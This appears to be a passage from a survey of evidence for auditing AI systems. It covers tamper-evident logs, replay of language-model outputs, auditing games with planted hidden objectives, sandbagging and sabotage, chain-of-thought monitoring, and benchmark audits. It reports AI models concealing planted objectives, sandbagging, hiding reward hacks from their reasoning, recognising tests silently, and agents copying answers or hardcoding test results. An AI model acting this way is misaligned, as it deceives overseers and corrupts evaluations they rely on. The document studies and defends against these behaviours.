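- Anything in the ledger but not in the harness's record was an omission.
- Anything in the record but not in the ledger was a fabrication or a changed entry.

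This comparison flagged all 28 false records and also exposed gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of its 28 records were missing calls, although all 19 looked complete.

The researchers then fixed their rules in advance and tested them on 84 new runs with another company's model. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm about fabrications in the 84 clean records. In an earlier set, three people read each altered record, and the majority noticed only 37% of the alterations, while the best AI reader noticed about half.

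One lesson from these tests is that logs should record both the model's messages and the effects of its actions. In a further experiment, the harness changed a failed software test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the ledger of model messages also contained the false result. The process log still contained the test program's failure exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

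Another safeguard is to match each piece of evidence only once. A model with access to the rules got 35 fabrications past the comparison by copying genuine sentences from elsewhere in the record. A one-line change stopped this in the next round, but the stricter rule also flagged two of 21 clean records from one harness.

The second log requires little code or storage. The core of the system is about 230 lines of code, and the ledger needs about as much space as the records it checks, or nearly three times as much in the form the researchers stored it. Ensuring that the agent cannot bypass the logging program is harder. In the 84 new runs, the agent could reach the outside world only through that program, which is easier to arrange in a test environment than in a company where an agent uses dozens of services.

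The company that runs both logs could still falsify them. Dai and colleagues therefore obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in those runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. An auditor could use the same check on a company she does not trust, if the provider keeps copies and will share them. These copies would not show what the agent's tools did.

### Anchoring a log with an outside party

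*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that even if a log only accepts additions, an auditor still has to trust the company that runs it. The company can reduce the need for trust by regularly giving an outside party a checkpoint, which is a copy of the log's latest fingerprint.

The flight recorder does this in batches of, for example, 100 entries. It combines their fingerprints in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one fingerprint remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. To show that an entry belongs to the batch, the company needs to supply only seven other fingerprints, because seven rounds of pairing reduce 100 entries to one. The recorder links each batch to the one before, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. It posts the resulting 32-byte fingerprint on a public blockchain.

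Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. A plain hash chain caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, but missed changes to the last entry. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* has a similar weakness, because nothing records how long its log should be. Batching fixed this in the flight recorder's tests. Only the outside anchor exposed a company that kept two complete but conflicting versions of its log and showed each to a different person.

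At the fees the researchers assumed, anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 costs $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for tampering. At one entry per second, a batch of 100 leaves entries unanchored for up to 100 seconds. A batch of ten cuts this to ten seconds but raises the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

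A blockchain is often unnecessary. The choice depends mainly on whom the parties already trust:

| Anchor | What the auditor must trust | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| None | The company | Internal audits, with storage that prevents overwriting |
| Signed summary of the log | The holder of the signing key | Parties that accept that key |
| Public transparency log or timestamping service | Its operator | Parties that agreed on the operator in advance |
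| Public blockchain | That the network keeps running and its history stays fixed | Disputes between parties that agreed on nobody |

A bank and its regulator can easily agree on a timestamping service, but two companies whose agents deal with each other for the first time may have no prior agreement at all.

Like any hash chain, an anchored log can still be false or incomplete, and a fingerprint can't restore a log that the company has lost. A company can also delay the next anchor to gain time to edit its log, so somebody has to watch for late anchors. An anchor is therefore most useful on a log that the agent's software does not write. Dai and colleagues anchored such a log by having a public service timestamp their ledger.

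### When the log is missing

Evidence also disappears through ordinary work. For example, an employee might copy a report written by several agents into a ticketing system that discards the record of which agent wrote which passage. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a way to recover some of this information. Each agent's choice of words carries a faint statistical pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys moves a window along the text, looks for places where the pattern changes, and assigns each passage to an agent.

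Nian and colleagues report that in tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, it scored 21.5–24.5% on agent-level attribution, while other methods scored 0–4.2%. The method's lower scores are hard to interpret because random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time, but the other methods' near-zero scores suggest that the measure is stricter than a simple share of correct guesses.

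The company has to build in the patterns before the agents write anything and keep the keys. Even then, the method identifies only which agent wrote each passage, not which tools the agents used or whether a person approved the result.

### Proving a computation without revealing the model

An investigator may also want to know whether the bank's approved model produces a score of 580 for an application. She could run the model herself, but the bank may refuse to hand it over because it is valuable. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs for this kind of audit.

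The bank first commits to a fingerprint of the approved model. It then converts the model into a circuit, a long series of additions and multiplications. For an input *x* and a score *y*, the bank's software produces a proof that it knows secret weights *w*, matching the fingerprint, for which

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

where *C* is the circuit. The auditor can check the proof without learning the weights. If the approved model would have produced a different score, the bank can't make a valid proof without breaking the cryptography.

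The researchers measured the cost on a simple credit-style model with 110 parameters and took the figures for secure hardware from tests of image models:

| Method | Time to produce one result | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| No proof | 4.7 microseconds | The bank |
| Proof for every result | About 0.6 seconds | The cryptography |
| Proof for 1% of results | 5.7 milliseconds on average | The cryptography, and the bank for results outside the sample |
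| Secure hardware | 1.05 to 2.13 times the normal time | The hardware's manufacturer |

Proving every result takes more than 100,000 times as long as running the model, but one proof takes only 0.6 seconds, which is fast enough when a regulator asks about one refused loan. The auditor can check the proof in about 0.15 seconds, months later and without the bank's help. For a continuous stream of decisions, it is better to prove only a sample, but if the bank proves 1% of its results, a single false result has a 99% chance of going undetected.

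The largest model in the tests had 3.5 million parameters and took about eight seconds. Large language models have billions of parameters, so these results do not show that a company could prove every answer a chatbot gives.

A valid proof also leaves several questions unanswered. The bank might prove statements about the approved model while using another one for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software behaved differently during emissions tests. This matters little for the refused applicant, because a proof that the approved model gives her 580 establishes her score whichever model the bank ran. It matters much more for a claim about how the bank treats all its customers.

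The proof covers a rounded version of the model, with a relative error of up to one in a thousand. Near a cut-off of 600, this is up to 0.6 points, enough to change the result for an applicant whose score is that close. Some of these proofs also depend on cryptography that a large quantum computer could break, so they may lose their value as evidence within the lifetime of a long-term archive. The auditor also learns only what the proven statement covers, so a proof that the model computed a score of 580 is no evidence that the model is fair or that the applicant's data was correct.

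### Why a replay can give a different answer

An ordinary credit model should give the same score for the same version and input. If the bank used a language model, the investigator could resubmit the stored input and get a different answer, for three main reasons.

The first is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. Engineers can set the "temperature" to zero, so the software always picks the most probable token, or store the seed used to generate the random numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this randomness from differences that arise in the calculation itself, which a seed does not control.

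Those differences come mostly from batching. A server handles several users' requests together to save time, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the result. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

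Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a chip repeating the same multiplication gives exactly the same result. Answers to the same request differ because the server processes it in different batches. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different completions.

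Finally, the provider may have changed the model without changing its name. An investigator who gets a different answer can't easily tell whether the model changed or only the batch. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that detects a switch to a cheaper or less precise version by comparing outputs. These comparisons are much easier to interpret if an unchanged model always gives the same answer.

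### Making replay possible

Engineers can now remove the effect of batches. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that always adds numbers in the same order, regardless of batch size. One model then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the first version's loss of throughput at about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how its developers built on this work to add a repeatable mode to SGLang, software for running language models.

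Newer designs are meant to reduce this overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) is based on the observation that most requests don't need exact repetition. It generates text quickly, checks the requests that do need it, and redoes any part that differs from the repeatable result. A company could therefore turn on repeatability for hiring decisions but not for casual chat. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the size and layout of the batches fixed, so that standard software always performs the same calculation.

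*CoRun* (2026) also uses fixed layouts, and it ties the random numbers to each request rather than its place in the batch. When 32 prompts were run alone and then together on each of three models, the tokens and their probabilities matched exactly. The answers were at most eight tokens long, so the test is weak evidence about long documents.

Even with such software, the investigator can repeat the calculation only if someone kept:

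- the exact model, or a dated version that the provider has promised to keep available
- the complete input, including hidden instructions and any documents the system retrieved
- the sampling settings and the random seed
- the versions of the software, the type of chip and the batch settings
- for an agent, the result of every tool call

Mahale notes that a replay is valid only on the same combination of software and hardware, so recording the names of old versions is not enough if nobody can run them any more. A company that rents a model over the internet has little control over the software or hardware and depends on its provider. When an agent's run is replayed, the replay has to use the stored tool results. Otherwise the agent might send an email again, or read a customer record that has changed since the original run.

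If an exact replay is impossible, the investigator can run the same model many times. She might submit a CV 200 times with each of two dates of birth and compare how often the model recommends the applicant. This would show how the model tends to treat the two ages, but the stored output is still the only evidence of its answer in March.

An exact replay also helps show which step of an agent's work caused a decision. The investigator changes one step, keeps the random numbers the same and sees whether the outcome changes. This has become more pressing in the EU. Mahale points out that a right to an explanation has applied there since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the start of the logging duties that could supply the evidence.

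The method can still mislead. In Mahale's example, an agent retrieves a value of 0 or 1. A later tool call copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two values. In a run where the tool call reverses the value, the outcome is 0.5 whatever the agent retrieved, so changing the retrieved value appears to have no effect. But if the investigator holds the tool call's result fixed and changes only the retrieved value, the outcome changes by 0.5. She needs the original random numbers to recognise such a run, so Mahale wants providers to record them.

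## Experiments on finding planted faults in models

When an audit of a deployed model finds no fault, nobody can be sure whether the model is sound or the auditors missed something. Researchers can remove this doubt by planting a fault themselves. They train a model to have the fault, and often to deny having it, then give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is. These experiments are the only evidence about model audits with a known right answer. By giving some auditors more access or better tools and counting who finds the fault, researchers can measure how much each helps.

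### A model with a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known of these auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. The target's hidden objective was to give whatever answers reward models supposedly score highly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the researchers planted it:

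1. They trained the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

Noticing the chocolate was not enough to win, because an auditor had to identify the objective that caused it and dozens of other odd behaviors.

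*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This is weak evidence that wider access helps, because only one team lacked it. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the query-only team. The result also can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered, because the same teams had both.

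A human team can't repeat an audit without knowing what it found the first time, but a language model can start afresh on each run. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an automated agent investigated the same target and found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. For comparison, four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time, although somebody would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

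### Training data or weights?

Later experiments separated the two kinds of access. Some of the automated agents used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could succeed if the autoencoder's own training text included the fake Oxford documents, but failed if it did not. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way of searching the training data.

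Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then built a different tool, which turns a model's internal activity into sentences, and trained it only on generic text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool and no training data found the objective in 12–15% of runs. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other tools for inspecting the model. Auditors can therefore sometimes find an objective from the weights without the training data, though in this game they usually failed.

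Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the fake documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with the full data assumed that the flaw came from the later stages and mostly looked there. This is an example of the problem Waltersdorfer and colleagues warned about, that a mass of records can obscure the relevant ones.

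Training data may also be less useful in practice than it was in the game. The fake documents described the flaw outright, so a search for "reward model" found them almost immediately. A bank's training data, for example, is unlikely to include a paper explaining why its credit model discriminates.

### Fourteen flaws in 56 models

An auditing tool may do well on a single test model by chance. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 different flaws, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each flaw in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a stronger or a weaker method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

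The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any matched the planted flaw. This scoring is lenient, since a real auditor who reported ten possible faults, nine of them wrong, would soon lose credibility.

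| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent talks to the model and can change its instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The auditor writes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
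| Petri | The agent reads results from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, but they worked this well only when a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, all three did about as well as ordinary chat, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

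One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, so an auditor who never claimed to work there had little chance of noticing the flaw. When the user sampling tool made the model write users' messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, as in its training conversations. The agent followed this up and found the flaw in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it. None of the tools that inspect internal activity helped with this flaw.

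Those tools did help with some other models. With chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16. It found the bias in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with a tool that answers questions about the model's internal activity. But an auditor who finds a clue may not understand it. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder picked up a concept related to the format of programming contest problems, yet the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

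Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all tools, the agent found 51.3% of the flaws in the easiest group of targets, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession. In that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

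These rates indicate how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model is flawed. Suppose one model in ten has a flaw of this kind and the auditor never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance from 10% to about 8% if she finds 22.2% of flaws, and to about 4.5% if she finds 58%.

### False alarms

*AuditBench* can't show how often auditors report a flaw in a sound model, because every model in it has a flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models to measure this. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not. Some of the models had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

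A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes of the models' internal activity to look for signs of deception. They classified only one model correctly, fewer than random guessing would have on average. They missed one sandbagger and flagged all three sound models, mainly because the quirks looked suspicious.

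In the second phase the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They now found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the test in question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The same training sometimes improved the sound models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was a sandbagger.

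This may not matter much for harm prevention, because a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it on an example before testing it. Accountability is harder, because a regulator who suspects that a company built a model to hide its abilities has to distinguish a model that was hiding them from one that improved because of the training.

Auditors did far better against models that did not try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit methods on two harmless models and three trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Neither this experiment nor the sandbagging game is large enough to give a reliable error rate.

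### How much access auditors need

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying a model is not enough to audit it rigorously. With white-box access, auditors can also attack the model more effectively, interpret its internal activity and train it further. With outside-the-box access to training data and documentation, they can examine how the company developed the model and design more targeted tests.

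The *AuditBench* results seem to count against this argument. On models with the stronger training against confession, the white-box tools did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat. The auditor may partly explain this, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is far behind the best models of late 2026, and a more capable agent might have understood the clue about programming contests. The black-box tools also need more access than the public usually gets. An ordinary chatbot app doesn't let people write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format, so a company could offer "black-box access" and still withhold the three most effective tools.

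The other games support more of the argument, but for particular kinds of access. By training the model, auditors exposed a sandbagger that prompts and probes had missed. They found the hidden objective through access to training data. Reading internal activity, which people most often associate with a white-box audit, has the most mixed record.

Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum and ask when auditors need more. The experiments suggest that the answer depends on the claim being audited. Chat alone reliably exposed flattery, because a model with this flaw flatters nearly every user. Finding a flaw that appears only with certain users takes a wide range of queries, and there are theoretical limits on what any number of queries can rule out. An auditor should be able to train a model to check whether it is hiding an ability, and will probably need its training data to find out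 why it behaves as it does.

### Written reasoning as a record

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This record is in plain language and easy to keep, but its value for audits depends on whether the model writes down what actually influenced the answer.

In a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. With no other instructions, the model always gave one. When the researchers added a line of code indicating that even numbers earned a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. An auditor who could read only what the model wrote would see a wrong answer with no explanation.

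Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa of Google, 2026) describes an accident in which a penalty for reward hacks, shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, also applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

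Suppose the model used 100 hacks at the start and mentioned 89 of them in its written reasoning, leaving out 11. If the total rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, the model would have used 126 hacks by the end, mentioning 80 and leaving out 46. An auditor who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have reported a drop of about 10%, although the total had risen by 26%.

This was a small training run that did not produce a released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

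Even at the end of the run, the model's reasoning openly discussed nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so it was still worth reading. An admission in the reasoning is useful evidence against a model, but the lack of one is only weak evidence in its favour. How weak depends on the model's training, which an auditor can't judge from the reasoning alone. Developers should therefore record whether they ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning, even by accident.

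Newer models may also need less written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it. He adds that OpenAI found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Turning internal activity into text

If a model leaves something out of its reasoning, an auditor may still find it in the activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a natural language autoencoder, which uses two copies of the model to translate activations into text. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In the published versions,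 the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

The researchers applied the tool to the test with the odd number, and its descriptions mentioned a reward for even numbers. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the edited text back into activations and fed the difference into the model. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, which is good evidence that the description had captured something that influenced the answer.

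The tool also suggests that models recognise tests more often than their reasoning shows. In tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs that the model recognised the test in 16% of cases, although it never mentioned this. On a popular coding benchmark the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results may not predict how it behaves in use. The percentages can be used to compare tests, but they don't measure how often a model actually recognises one.

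Descriptions of activations are poor evidence on their own because the tool produces some false claims. For example, one description attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain them. Auditors can catch such errors by checking the text, but they have no similar way to check a claim about what the model was about to do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring words. They recommend using the tool to find possible explanations and then testing these by other means.

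The tool needs access to the model's weights. It generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on every word of a long transcript is impractical. Like a replay, it works on an old decision only if someone kept the exact model and input.

Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A court or regulator has even more reason for caution, because the company accused of a fault would usually also have built and run the tool.

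### Planted and natural flaws

A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model in one narrow habit changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal activity, while a flaw that emerges gradually may leave more diffuse traces. Auditors can also compare a model that has a planted flaw with the original. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares the neurons of a retrained model with those of the original and finds that this helps an auditor uncover hidden behaviours. If a flaw developed during the original training, there may be no earlier version without it to use for comparison.

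Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason in writing about when to do it. A model that decided on its own to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, though it might also adapt when auditors tried to restore its performance.

For these reasons, a success rate of 58% on planted flaws is not an estimate of how many natural flaws auditors would find. The tools may also rank differently on natural flaws, because their ranking in *AuditBench* changed with how the researchers planted the same flaws. The scoring is artificial too, because the models already had quirks before any flaws were planted, and agents got no credit for reporting real problems that nobody had planted.

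Auditors have also had some success in finding flaws that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool's descriptions mentioned the language well before the model started writing in it, as if the user were a native speaker of that language writing in English. They suspected that the prompts in some training examples had been translated into English while the answers had been left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. An outside auditor with the same tool but no access to that data could have reached this plausible explanation but could not have confirmed it.

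## Checking published evaluation results

Researchers in an auditing game know which fault they planted, but nobody has a known correct answer against which to check a published test score. If a developer reports that its model solves 80% of a set of coding tasks, an outsider who doubts the figure has to check it using the evaluation records.

### What a complete trail holds

| Record | Error that can go unnoticed without it |
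|---|---|
| Exact model version | The provider changes the model but keeps its name, so two scores describe different models |
| Exact task version | Someone repairs the tasks, and the score rises although the model is the same |
| Prompts | Two instructions conflict, and the model loses points for following one of them |
| Tools and agent software | The software crashes, or it contains some of the answers |
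| Sampling settings | A limit on length cuts off answers that would have been correct |
| Number of attempts | The tester reports the best of five attempts as if it were the only one |
| Full transcripts | The agent looks up the answer instead of solving the task |
| Grader, with its instructions and decisions | The grader rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones |
| Score for each task | A good average covers up failure on one kind of task |
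| Exclusions, with reasons | The tester drops tasks that the model failed |

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports several of these errors from 21,730 tests of AI agents, covering nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). Some providers swapped a model's weights without notice. When agents could not find the information for a task in AssistantBench, a test of web research, the task instructions required a blank answer, but the agent software required an answer and a separate field set to "false". Some models then submitted their explanation for abstaining as the answer, which lowered their scores.

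A reader can't make up for a missing setting by guessing its effect. In 21 of the researchers' 36 comparisons, longer reasoning left a model's accuracy the same or reduced it, though one might expect it to help.

An agent's reported success rate can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets and how the tester scores them. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task on each attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. Its chance of succeeding all five times is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A tester could truthfully report any of these three figures, but the 33% figure matters most to a customer who wants a dependable agent.

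Exclusions usually have a smaller effect. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research group runs only the 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own computers. A model that solves 400 of the 484 scores 82.6%. On the full set it would score between 80.0% and 83.2%, depending on the other 16 tasks. Developers often advertise differences between models that are smaller than this 3.2-point range.

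### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives the bug report and the code as it was before the repair, and its solution counts only if it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 older tasks and keeping 500.

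In February 2026 the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, of which the first is faulty tests. Engineers audited 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82:

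- 49 had tests that insisted on details of one particular solution, so they rejected many correct ones.
- 26 had tests for features that the task description did not mention.
- 7 had other faults.

One task from the first group is to change a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a task from the second group, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

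The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and correct solutions probably fail less often on the other 362, since o3 solved those consistently. If nobody could pass the 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure progress.

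OpenAI's second reason is that some of the tasks were in models' training data. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

To look for more such cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them to the models, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases and then reviewed the published examples by hand.

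This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points this added to their scores. The two faults also interact, because a test that requires a function name the task doesn't state penalises a capable model that has never seen the fix and favours one that remembers it. The same score could therefore understate one model's ability and overstate another's.

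OpenAI competes with other companies whose models are ranked on this benchmark, so it has a stake in the audit's outcome. But it names the tasks in its examples, so anyone can look up their descriptions, tests and original fixes.

### Errors that only the transcripts exposed

The audit could find bad tests by reading the tasks, but finding out how an agent got its answer requires reading a transcript of what it did. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for specified behaviours, and checked a sample of the results by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, the agent had found the benchmark's answers online. On the other two benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests.

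Transcripts also showed failures that weren't clearly the agent's fault. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though it might have failed even without the obstacle.

The researchers also found an error in the official code of TAU-bench, which tests agents as customer service staff. One agent's instructions included worked examples, some of which were actual tasks from the test. The researchers noticed this only after they had paid for the runs, and they threw out that agent's results. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan had earlier documented this kind of error, called data leakage, across many scientific fields that use machine learning.

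In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) re-examined TAU-bench's 50 airline tasks using results from 13 models and found faults in 25 of them. In nine tasks, the official answer contradicted the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these 25 tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

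These averages imply that models solved only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks that consistently. However, the researchers began their search with tasks that almost every model failed, and removing the hardest half of any test raises the average even if nothing is wrong with the tasks. The evidence for the correction therefore comes from the manual check of each task and from another team that had independently found many of the same faults.

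Other reviews of transcripts found less. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own records for cheating and had people confirm each successful case:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agents did | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 40 | Found the solution online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Copied the fix from a newer version of the software | o3: 2 |
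| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | o4-mini: 5 |

Five dishonest passes in 498 tasks add one percentage point to a score. On most of its benchmarks, CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. CAISI may have missed some cases, but low counts are also useful, because a reader who sees only the score can't tell whether cheating added one point or 20.

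Comparisons can also remain reliable when a benchmark has faults. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points, but the order of the 19 agents hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). A company would probably have chosen well if it had used the old scores to pick the best agent, but it would have been misled about how often that agent fails.

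Terminal-Bench now requires transcripts of successful attempts, but not failed ones, for its public ranking, according to its *Leaderboard integrity update*. These transcripts help reviewers catch scores that are too high, but are much less useful for catching scores that are too low, because faults like those in the airline tasks show up mainly in failed attempts.

Reading transcripts at this scale depends on language models, which make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that spotting a specified behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. They advise evaluators to compare the model's labels with human labels on transcripts that nobody used to write the labelling instructions. Reviewers also need the full instructions the agent received so they can judge whether a shortcut was forbidden.

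### One score for six sources

A perfectly repeatable test can still mislead, as Zhao shows with CatchBench, a benchmark he helped create. It tests tools that look for AI agents with more permissions than their tasks require, and it contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. One of the tools combines five rules based on security guidance and has an overall F1 score of 0.654.

F1 is a number from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms:

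F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

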